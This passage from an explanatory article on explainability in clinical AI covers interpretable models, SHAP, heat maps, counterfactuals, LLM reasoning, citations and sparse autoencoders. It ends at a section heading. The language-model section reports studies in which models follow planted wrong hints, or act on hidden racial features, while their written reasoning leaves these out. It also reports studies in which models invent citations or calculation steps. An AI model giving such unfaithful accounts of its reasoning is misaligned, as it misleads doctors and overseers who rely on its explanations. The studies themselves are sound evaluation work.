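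A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much findings leaked information about the final label in four designs. The basic concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 and the worst design scored 0.108. One design scored only 0.002 because it predicted the label from the image without relying on the findings.

Prototype models explain a prediction by comparing the new case with earlier ones. In a design that Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues published in 2019, the network learns a set of typical image patches for each category. It then measures how closely each patch matches some part of a new image and adds up the weighted results. A radiologist might see that the model rated a breast lump as suspicious because its edge resembled the spiky edge of a known cancer. But the network uses its own measure of resemblance, which nobody can read, so two patches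 could match because of their brightness rather than their shape.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin, who also helped build 2HELPS2B, argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. A post hoc explanation can't match a black box everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the black box. An interpretable model provides its own explanation, which is always faithful to what the model computes. If it is also as accurate as the black box, there is little reason to use the black box.

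Rudin also gives practical reasons to prefer simple models. Doctors can combine a risk estimate with other information more sensibly if they can see what the estimate already includes, as in the earlier lactate example. Complicated models also make data-entry mistakes more likely. Rudin's example is a criminal justice score with more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries at random, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

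The argument depends on whether interpretable models are as accurate as opaque ones. Rudin calls a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, and thinks one seldom occurs with tables of meaningful features. But Xu and colleagues hold that interpretable models tend to do worse on large and complex data. Four comparisons on patient data, all using the area under the curve as their measure, mostly support Rudin.

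| Task | Readable model | More complex model |
|---|---|---|
| Seizures during EEG | 0.819 (2HELPS2B) | 0.837 (21-variable regression) |
| Death from pneumonia | 0.858 (additive model with pairs) | 0.849 (boosted trees) |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.783 (additive model with pairs) | 0.784 (boosted trees) |
| Past heart attack | 0.843 (explainable boosting machine) | 0.844 (TabICL) |

Boosted trees combine so many small decision trees that nobody can follow them all. TabICL is a tabular foundation model, a neural network that can make predictions from a new table without being retrained. In the heart attack study, it took about 19 minutes to make predictions for 88,413 people, while the readable model took a tenth of a second. All ten models that Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested scored between 0.8395 and 0.8440. Leaving out two answers that mostly reflected an existing heart diagnosis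 lowered every model's score by about 0.05, so the choice of data mattered far more than the choice of model. However, the study identified past heart attacks that people reported themselves, and the results may not hold for predicting future ones.

Newer opaque models are the main challenge to Rudin's premise. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.854 for TabPFN, another tabular foundation model, on 49 general tables, against 0.828 for boosted trees. A readable model that only matched boosted trees would fall behind if that lead held for patients, but results on patient data are mixed. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the later TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 on a diabetes table against 0.828 for boosted trees, a lead smaller than the variation between runs. It did clearly worse than boosted trees on two intensive care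 databases, scoring 0.792 against 0.819 on one and 0.759 against 0.792 on the other.

Size can make even an additive model hard to read. The pneumonia model had 56 graphs, which a committee could go through in an afternoon. The readmission model had more than 4,000, so Caruana and colleagues showed only the six that added most to each patient's risk. A doctor could use these to understand one prediction, but a committee would struggle to find another misleading pattern like the asthma rule among thousands of graphs.

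For images, there is less evidence, and it is less favourable. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, says that many techniques make image models more interpretable without making them less accurate. On bird photographs, Chen and colleagues' prototype models were up to 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks. A 2021 prototype model for mammograms, by Alina Barnett, Rudin and colleagues, classified the edges of breast lumps as accurately as a black box trained on the same images. The concept bottleneck models that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020 graded knee arthritis on X-rays about as well as an ordinary network. However, Espinosa Zarlenga notes that models whose lists of concepts come from software instead of experts still tend to perform worse than opaque networks. All of these models also contain a neural network that nobody can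 read, so equal accuracy doesn't show that a fully readable model would be as accurate.

Readable models can also take more work to build, as Rudin acknowledges. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 tables and found that those designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train. The extra training time matters little for a hospital score that may affect thousands of patients. Vendors have a stronger reason to avoid readable models, because it is harder to charge for a formula that anyone can copy.

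Rudin suggests two possible rules. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The weaker rule fits the evidence better, because the accuracy lost by choosing a readable model varies from task to task. With the reported figures, a hospital could see whether it was giving up a readable model for an accuracy gain of 0.02 or 0.001.

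## Explanations computed for opaque models

A hospital that chooses an opaque model for its extra accuracy can still explain each output with a separate method that runs or inspects the trained model. Some methods divide a risk score among the patient's findings, and others highlight the parts of a scan that most affected the output. Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the patient's data that would have changed the output.

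### Dividing a risk score among findings

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is widely used to explain risk scores. Lundberg and Lee adapted it from a game theory rule for sharing a team's winnings among its players in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). In SHAP, the players are the patient's findings, and the winnings are the difference between the patient's predicted risk and a baseline.

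Suppose a sepsis model gives a typical patient a risk of 10%. High lactate alone raises the risk to 20%, and low blood pressure alone raises it to 16%, but a patient with both has a risk of 40%. SHAP divides the extra 30 percentage points between the two findings. It adds the findings one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the increase each one produces.

| Order | Points for lactate | Points for blood pressure | Total |
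|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Blood pressure first | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Average | 17 | 13 | 30 |

For a model with *n* findings, the number of points for finding *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

The sum runs over every group *S* of the other findings, including the empty group, and |*S*| is the number of findings in the group. *v*(*S*) is the model's estimate when it has only the findings in *S*, so the second bracket is the change in the estimate when finding *i* is added to *S*. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly that group comes before *i*. For lactate, this gives ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (40 − 16) = 17. With 20 findings, there are more than 500,000 groups for each finding, so software usually estimates the answer from a sample.

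Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only way of adding up contributions that has three properties they consider desirable. The contributions and the baseline add up to the model's output, a missing finding contributes nothing, and a finding's contribution never falls when the model changes to make that finding matter more.

However, most models can't run with a finding missing, so somebody has to decide how to handle the gap. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof leaves this choice open. The example above replaced the missing finding with a normal value. Lundberg and Lee's definition instead averages the model's output over patients who share the known findings, but some of their approximations replace the missing finding with values from patients in general.

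This choice can change which findings are credited with raising the predicted risk. Suppose half of all patients have both high lactate and low blood pressure, and the other half have neither. The model ignores blood pressure and predicts a risk of 40% if lactate is high and 10% if it isn't. The average prediction is 25%, so for a patient with both findings, the explanation has to divide 15 percentage points between them. Filling blanks from patients in general gives all 15 to lactate. Averaging over patients who share the known findings gives 7.5 to each, because every patient with low blood pressure also has high lactate. A doctor who saw the second result would wrongly conclude that the model had used blood pressure.

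### What the points do not mean

A feature can receive SHAP points without causing the illness. In the first example, lactate gets 17 points because the model associates high lactate with sepsis. But sepsis raises lactate, so a drug that only lowered lactate would leave the infection untreated. Van der Velden (2023), in *Explainable AI*, notes that explanation methods would have to incorporate causal relationships to go beyond correlation.

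The points also don't show how the score would change if a finding changed. If the patient's lactate returned to normal, the estimate would fall from 40% to 16%, a drop of 24 points rather than 17. This is because the two findings together add 14 points more than their separate effects, and SHAP gives half of that to each. A doctor who sees only "lactate 17, blood pressure 13" can't tell that the risk is so high because the two findings occur together.

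The points also do not show that the output is right. If the software read a normal lactate result in the wrong unit, the points would still add up.

### Heat maps on scans

A saliency map, or heat map, colours the parts of an image that most affected a network's output. The simplest version calculates a gradient for each pixel, which measures how much the score for a diagnosis would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.

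Grad-CAM, a common method in medical imaging, uses a late stage of the network, where the image has become a stack of coarse grids that respond to different patterns. It weights each grid by its effect on the score for a finding such as pneumonia, adds the grids together, removes negative values and stretches the result over the X-ray. The network in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) had 10 by 10 grids for X-rays of 320 by 320 pixels, so each cell covered about a thousand pixels.

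LIME hides various patches of the image, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The patches with the largest weights are the explanation.

A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output, but Rudin objects that it doesn't show how the network used them. A bright patch at the bottom of a lung could mean the network responded to the density of a shadow, the shape of its edge or a tube lying across it.

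### "The alert would not have fired if..."

Suppose the sepsis alert fires at a risk of 30% or more. The patient with a risk of 40% would not have triggered it if their lactate had been normal (a risk of 16%) or if their blood pressure had been normal (a risk of 20%). Both counterfactual explanations are true, and a doctor who sees only one may not realise that the other finding was also needed to trigger the alert.

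To find a counterfactual, a program searches for the altered patient data *x*′ that

minimise distance(*x*, *x*′) while keeping risk(*x*′) below 30%.

Developers have to define the distance, such as by deciding how large a change in lactate counts as equal to a given change in blood pressure. They also need to exclude changes that are useless to the patient, such as being thirty years younger. For images, the program has to draw a new picture. In van der Velden's example, the original is a chest X-ray with pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung, and the new picture shows how the X-ray would have to look for the classifier not to report fluid.

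Counterfactuals about risk scores are easier to check than SHAP points, because anyone who can run the model can enter the changed values and see whether the alert disappears. But they are easy to mistake for medical advice. A drug that raised the patient's blood pressure would stop the alert without treating the infection. Counterfactual images are harder to check, because the program that draws them may also alter something else, such as the outline of the heart, and that could be what changes the output.

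### Heat maps from networks that know nothing

A faithful heat map should change if the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing the weights of an image-recognition network with random numbers, working backwards from the output in 17 steps until the whole network was random.

The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially. But Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map throughout, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backprop with Grad-CAM. The Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird after several steps, but it no longer reliably distinguished evidence for the label from evidence against it.

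In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. A map that neatly traces the heart and lungs could easily reassure a radiologist, even if it reveals nothing about the diagnosis.

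*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues in response that the test's results depend on the task. Its experiments used pictures with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and networks trained to identify only one of them. Both plain gradients and Guided Backprop highlighted the right object and passed the test there. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it seemed, although a hospital would still want to know how well the method works on the kind of scan it uses.

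### Comparisons with radiologists' markings

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven heat map methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a set of chest X-rays, and a separate group of three marked the same X-rays to show how closely people agree. The researchers measured how much each heat map overlapped the first group's outlines and how often its hottest point fell inside them, which is called the hit rate.

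Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but on average its overlap was about a quarter lower than the second group's and its hit rate 29.4% lower. It did worst on findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. The networks detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, with an area under the curve of 0.969, but the hottest point landed on the device only 36% of the time. On a set of 520 findings from the same collection, Chapagai and colleagues measured a hit rate of at most 57.5% for Grad-CAM and 88.8% for radiologists.

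A low hit rate doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful. The network may have used the wrong part of the X-ray, in which case a faithful map should miss the disease. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether the network or the map caused the misses. Conversely, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *MedicalPatchNet* that a map can outline the fluid around a lung perfectly and still be a bad explanation if the network based its answer on something else.

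Wienholt and colleagues avoid the problem by using a network that cuts an X-ray into 64 squares, scores each separately and averages the scores. A map of those scores shows exactly how much each square contributed. The network classified X-rays about as well as an ordinary one (0.907 against 0.908), and its maps had a hit rate of 48.5%, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network. A doctor still can't see why a particular square got its score.

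Heat maps match experts' markings much better on some tasks. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a hit rate of 91% on 912 lung scans and an average overlap of 0.72, where 1 means the map and the radiologists' outline coincide. But researchers have also cited poorly matching maps as support for a model. *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* calls its heat maps "compelling evidence" that the model had learned real signs of disease, although their average overlap with experts' markings was 0.08.

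### Looking for a misleading cue

Developers often use explanations to check whether a model relies on a spurious cue, something that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. For example, the explanation method LIME revealed that a wolf detector relied on snow. Wienholt and colleagues cite a medical case, a pneumonia network that sometimes relied on the "L" and "R" labels that mark left and right on X-rays.

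Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted such cues. In one experiment, they trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays after adding a hospital tag to the images of children who hadn't reached puberty. They counted a network as relying on the tag if it assigned more than 85% of other children's X-rays to the youngest group once the tag was added.

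When an X-ray contained the tag, four heat map methods usually highlighted it. Their maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, where scores above 0.75 count as high. But the maps also tended to highlight the tag when the network ignored it, scoring 0.46 to 0.61. None of the methods reliably revealed a network's reliance on a blurred background.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a program that identified dog breeds. Among people who hadn't been warned about possible spurious cues, the median rating for a faulty program was 4 out of 5 without explanations and 3 with any of the three types of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to clearly reject the program. Among people who had been warned, only those using TCAV rejected it, with a median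 of 2. TCAV measures how much a network depends on a concept that the user chooses, so the user must already suspect the right concept.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some post hoc explanations may effectively detect unknown cues. The type of cue probably matters a lot. A label in the corner of an X-ray is easy to notice once a heat map highlights it. But Adebayo and colleagues also mention a hip fracture model that relied on which scanner took the image, and a scanner's influence may be spread across the whole picture.

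### Fool's gold or a useful approximation?

Two papers from 2021 argue against relying on post hoc explanations in medicine. Hatherley and colleagues summarise and reply to both. In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, Boris Babic and colleagues call post hoc explanations "fool's gold", because they offer rationalisations of a model's output instead of the real reasons for it. Doctors want to question the system, and Babic and colleagues think a rationalisation can satisfy that wish without improving the doctors' understanding.

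Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* that explaining an output doesn't justify it. A heat map could correctly show that a network relied on a shadow in the lung, but the shadow could still be a harmless scar. They would rather hospitals rely on thorough testing of the model, including on patients from elsewhere.

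Hatherley and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations only approximate what a model does, but argue that approximations can still be useful. They quote the philosopher Andrés Páez's observation that idealisations and simulations help scientists understand the world even though they are literally false. An approximate explanation could give doctors functional understanding, the ability to predict how the output will change when the input does. Hatherley and colleagues also cite an experiment in which heat maps helped radiologists. They suggest adding "institutional explanations" of how the developers designed the system and what they did to avoid bias.

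The comparison with science shows that an inexact explanation can still be useful. But engineers can safely ignore friction because they know roughly when it matters, whereas doctors seldom know for which patients a SHAP chart or heat map will mislead them. Hatherley and colleagues suggest combining several explanations, and van der Velden recommends checking whether different methods agree. In Chapagai and colleagues' main network, however, LIME agreed only weakly with Grad-CAM and SHAP about how much of the evidence lay within the chest. A doctor who sees such a disagreement can tell that something is wrong but not which map to believe.

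An example from Hatherley and colleagues suggests a better check. A manager rejects a project for lack of money, but the real reason is worry about how it would affect the manager's own role. Lack of money may be a good justification, but it doesn't predict what the manager will do, because the manager would reject the project even if the money were found. Explanations of a model can fail in the same way, and developers can test for this by changing the input an explanation emphasises and running the model again. Functional understanding is worth having if the doctor can correctly predict the results of such tests. Otherwise, Babic and colleagues' criticism applies.

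### Debugging, auditing and reassurance

Developers are best placed to use post hoc explanations because they can follow them up with experiments. If heat maps keep highlighting the "L" label on an X-ray, a developer can cover it and see whether the diagnosis changes. If the diagnosis stays the same, the developer has lost only some time. Adebayo and colleagues' results support this use for visible cues that developers already suspect, but they don't justify declaring a model free of such faults just because its heat maps look sensible.

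Hospitals can use explanations in an audit, mainly to decide what to investigate. SHAP values averaged over thousands of patients might reveal that a sepsis score depends heavily on whether a doctor has ordered blood cultures, which accuracy figures alone wouldn't show. Chapagai and colleagues found that heat maps for X-ray models changed between hospitals, but the changes didn't show whether the models had become less reliable.

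A more serious problem came from the thresholds, which the researchers had set using X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. At Stanford, one network's sensitivity for oedema, or fluid in the lungs, fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. The network still ranked patients with oedema above most others, so resetting the threshold would have recovered many of the missed cases. A hospital can find this fault without heat maps by comparing the model's answers with radiologists' readings of a local sample.

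Explanations have the least support as reassurance that a model is right about an individual patient. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heat maps could warn of individual errors, using 303,768 decisions by each of two networks on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Depending on the network and site, between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false. The researchers measured how strongly each heat map concentrated on the chest and tested whether this distinguished correct findings from false ones.

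On the NIH X-rays, the concentration of one network's Grad-CAM maps had an area under the curve of 0.484, no better than chance, while the network's confidence, measured by how far its score was from the threshold, reached 0.646. In Hanoi, the figures were 0.618 for the maps and 0.685 for confidence. Adding the maps to a check that already used confidence made the check worse for this network in Hanoi, and made almost no difference for the other network at any site. In a test like Adebayo and colleagues', randomising a network's weights changed its maps, so the maps did depend on what the networks had learned.

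No radiologists read the maps in the study, and a radiologist might notice problems that a measure of concentration on the chest would miss. But false reports usually had maps just as plausible as those for correct ones, which is a good reason not to treat a sensible-looking map as evidence that a diagnosis is right.

Explanations of risk scores can still help staff catch some mistakes in a single patient's data, such as a lactate result recorded in the wrong unit. But finding no such mistake doesn't prove that the patient has sepsis.

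## Explanations written by language models

Software calculates a SHAP chart or a heat map from the model itself. A language model instead generates its explanation of a diagnosis as it does any other text, adding one word or part of a word at a time based on the text so far. This process doesn't guarantee that the explanation describes what led to the diagnosis.

If a language model gives its diagnosis first, the reasons it writes afterward can't have influenced that diagnosis. Many models instead write a "chain of thought", a series of steps that comes before the answer. These steps can affect the answer because the model generates it from text that includes them. But the answer may also depend on something in the case that the steps leave out.

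A written explanation can be medically sound without being faithful to what produced the answer. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports errors in only 8.8% of 1,008 assessments of reasoning by 17 models, and invented information was rare. An expert can find medical errors by reading an explanation, but can't tell from the text alone whether it is faithful. Researchers test faithfulness by changing the question and checking whether the answer and the stated reasons change with it.

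### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Without hints, the models got between 86% and 92% right. The researchers then added hints that gave a wrong answer, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B".

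| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Reasoning mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 | Almost never |

Claude could mention the hint and still follow it. When the models left the hint out, a reader saw only medical reasons for an option that the model had probably chosen because of the hint. Similarly, if a referral letter says "probably viral", a hospital's model might adopt that diagnosis and list symptoms that fit it, and the doctor could mistake this for an independent second opinion. Training doctors may not be enough to prevent such mistakes, since a review by Sánchez (2026), *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a trial in which wrong model advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy.

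*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a study of general rather than medical questions, argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint in the prompt that influenced its answer. An explanation can't list every influence on an answer, and omitting one is different from stating something false. But a doctor needs to know about an influence that was strong enough to change the answer.

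The result may also depend on the type of hint. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that models trained to follow instructions might be expected to follow an explicit hint. The same models rarely followed a subtler cue. When every example in the prompt had the correct answer in position B, they wrongly chose B on only 1% or 2% of the questions that followed.

### Changing a detail of the case

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited medical details in questions. In a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, they changed "acute" to "chronic". Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, still wrote about acute mountain sickness and chose the same drug. Other edits changed the patient's age or sex, or turned "reports fever" into "does not report fever".

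The researchers edited questions from four medical collections in this way and tested 11 open models, whose weights anyone can download. The breakdown below is based on their figures.

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning did not mention the new detail | 72.9% | 16.6% |
| Reasoning mentioned the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |

Two doctors reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible after 98.5% of the edits, so the 72.9% doesn't mean that the models were usually wrong to keep their answers. The problem is that their reasoning usually didn't reflect a clinically meaningful change. Some models might have taken the new detail into account without mentioning it, which this test can't detect.

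The 16.6% is stronger evidence of unfaithful reasoning. In these cases the edit apparently changed the answer, but a doctor couldn't have learned this from the stated reasons. However, two of the 11 models account for about half of this figure.

Xu, Gao and colleagues also damaged the reasoning, for example by deleting a step or cutting the text off halfway, and then had the model continue to an answer. Across 14 models, the median change in accuracy was about zero. When nine of the open models answered the questions without writing any reasoning, they typically did about as well. The paper calls such reasoning "decorative", meaning that the answer doesn't depend on it. Decorative reasoning can still help a doctor check an answer, as a textbook might.

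These rates may not apply to the best current models. The open models had at most 14 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models. The researchers had stored only the answers from the three commercial models, so they couldn't measure how those models' reasoning responded to edits. Exam questions are also fairly easy for many models, and a model working through a difficult case may depend much more on its written steps.

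### Right answers with wrong reasons

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models 150 MedQA questions and had them list the clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the listed concepts changed the answer when removed. The share was 21.2% when the original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong.

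One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini answered that tests would show low parathyroid hormone, caused by DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. Removing the small jaw and cleft palate from the question did not change the answer, but removing the heart defect did. Bolla and colleagues therefore class the jaw and palate as a rationalisation.

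But the model could have used all these findings even if the heart defect alone was enough to produce the same answer. Removing one finding at a time can't rule this out. Easy questions probably contain more evidence than a model needs, and models get more of them right, which could explain why correct answers looked less faithful. Chance may also have affected the results, because the models gave the same answer in only 73% to 96% of repeated runs. A model that often changes its answer between runs will seem to depend on more of its stated reasons. The study is good evidence that a correct answer doesn't guarantee faithful reasons, but it doesn't show that three-quarters of the reasons were false.

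*From Scores to Steps* (2025) describes a language model that reached the correct final number in a medical calculation but invented several things in the steps before it. The original test, MedCalc-Bench, would miss these errors because it checks only the final number and allows a wide margin. The paper instead marks the formula, the values taken from the patient's case, the arithmetic and the final answer separately. If a doctor reuses the working as well as the result, an invented laboratory value could end up in the patient's notes.

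### Citing a source

A language model can also support an answer by citing a source, usually through retrieval-augmented generation. Software splits guidelines and papers into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the doctor's question in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and adds them to the model's prompt. The model then writes an answer and cites the passages.

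Retrieval often finds the wrong passages. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts check a typical system on 200 questions from patients and exams. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages contained information needed for a good answer, and for 31% of the questions, none did. Of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited, 41.3% were relevant. Retrieval lowered the share of GPT-4o's responses that were factual from 68% to 62%. In a later test of nine models, rewriting the search query and filtering out irrelevant passages made retrieval more useful for all of them, but the two best still did no better than without retrieval.

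*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. Existence is the easiest to check, but models still cite sources that don't exist. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* examined 2,736 references that the model gave for orthopaedic recommendations. The model had made up 7% of them, and only 49% had no errors in details such as the title, year or database number.

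Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested whether sources support the clinical claims that language models make. They gave 14 models sections of four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, asked them 222 questions, and told them to attach an exact quotation to every clinical claim. These are the results for five of the models.

| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims the quotation fully supported |
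|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% |

Most unsupported claims went slightly beyond the quotation. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation supported the aspirin and the dose but didn't mention 12 weeks. The missing evidence was often elsewhere in the sections the model had received, but the model had quoted too little of it for a doctor to check the claim. When the researchers searched those sections, the share of Claude's claims with full support rose to 85.1%.

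These conditions were favourable because the researchers had based the questions on the guidelines, so the guidelines always contained the answers. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a claim supported by an out-of-date guideline can be wrong, and that a claim can be right without a guideline to support it.

Even so, a source that a doctor can check is probably more useful than an account of the model's reasoning. The doctor treating the pregnant patient needs to know whether the evidence supports aspirin, and can check that in the guideline whether or not the model used it. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025) found that models sometimes disregarded the evidence they had retrieved and still answered radiology questions correctly. A doctor can check a claim against a quotation in seconds, but has no comparable way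 to check what the model says about its own reasoning. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, physicians in the United States and the Netherlands described checking a model's references before relying on its answer.

A citation helps only if someone reads the source, and simply including one can make an answer look better supported than it is. The doctor also has to check the patient details the model used against the patient's record, because a guideline doesn't contain them.

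Tools designed for doctors may provide better sources. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare answers to 620 real questions from doctors. The physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 for source quality and ease of verification. But the questions came from OpenEvidence's users, and the company sent out the surveys. In the main analysis, the physicians judged source quality without seeing the citations, although results were similar for a group that did see them. Physicians who rated the same pair of answers agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict on which was easier to verify.

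### Reading the model's internal activity

Some researchers study a model's internal activity instead of the text it writes. As a neural network processes a scan or a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers. *Glyph* (2026), which studies models of clinical data, explains that a single number usually mixes several unrelated clinical concepts, so people can't interpret the list directly.

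A sparse autoencoder is a second network that separates the mixture. It turns the original list *x* into a much longer list of "features", sets all but the *K* largest to zero, and tries to rebuild the original from what is left:

*z* = TopK(*xW* + *b*), *x̂* = *zV* + *c*.

Here *z* is the list of features and *x̂* is the rebuilt list. Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *V* and *c* to make *x̂* as close as possible to *x*. Since only a few features can be active at once, each tends to represent one recognisable thing. *Glyph* uses 8,192 features. *PSF-Med* (2026) studies why a medical model changes its answer when somebody rewords the question. It uses about 16,000 features, with around 77 active for each word or part of a word.

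Researchers, or another language model, name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly and describing what they have in common. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found that names based on everyday text could be misleading in medicine. One feature labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart valve replacements in hospital notes.

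For medical images, a few features can carry much of the useful information. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) kept 87.8% of a model's performance on later tasks with 10 features in the best case. A language model could describe the features in words.

Ahsan and Wallace searched two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model for features that predicted from medical text whether a hospital patient was Black or white. The most predictive feature responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and imprisonment. They then turned this feature up while the model predicted from notes about 500 patients whether each might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Turning up a feature associated with white patients had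 little effect.

The models had to state each patient's race before answering, and turning up the feature usually made them state that the patient was Black. Yet none of their written reasons mentioned race, so a doctor reading the explanation would have missed the influence that the experiment revealed. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of race, because the feature also responded to violence and imprisonment, and turning it up may have introduced those ideas too.

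Turning the feature off had less reliable effects. When the smaller model generated patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black. The share fell to 46% with the feature off, compared with 64% when the researchers told the model to avoid stereotypes. But on more realistic tasks, such as assessing risk from a patient's notes, turning the feature off didn't reliably reduce bias.

Other researchers are trying to use features to correct medical models. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) changes features in models that write radiology reports, to control particular types of error. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) uses features during training to stop a model from basing risk predictions on quirks in how staff write their notes.

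Clinicians can't yet use sparse autoencoders in patient care. The autoencoders require access to the model's internal activity, which a hospital using a commercial chatbot normally doesn't have, and somebody has to interpret thousands of features. Developers can use them to look for hidden influences such as race and test whether those influences change the model's answers. A doctor still has to check a language model's answer against the cited source and the patient's record.

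## What trials show about explanations and clinicians' decisions

A good explanation makes a doctor more likely to follow an AI tool's advice when it is right and to reject it when it is wrong. An explanation that simply makes the doctor trust the tool more leads them to accept more of its advice, whether right or wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers aim for "appropriate trust", where clinicians accept advice only when it deserves their trust.

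A made-up example shows why the difference matters. A doctor answers yes or no in 100 cases, following 80% of a tool's correct advice and rejecting 60% of its wrong advice. An explanation then makes the doctor trust the tool more, so the doctor follows 90% of the correct advice but rejects only 30% of the wrong advice.

| Doctor's correct answers | Tool right in 90 cases | Tool right in 50 cases |
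|---|---|---|
| Without the explanation | 72 + 6 = 78 | 40 + 30 = 70 |
| With the explanation | 81 + 3 = 84 | 45 + 15 = 60 |

In both columns, the explanation makes the doctor worse at spotting wrong advice, yet overall accuracy rises with the better tool. A trial that reports only accuracy therefore can't show whether an explanation improved doctors' judgement.

A fair test of explanations also has to give all clinicians the same AI advice but explain it to only some of them. Many studies don't do this. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a literature review, found better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies, but these often compared doctors before and after they received AI help. In one, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included heat maps, but the advice alone might have produced that gain.

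### A trial with deliberately biased advice

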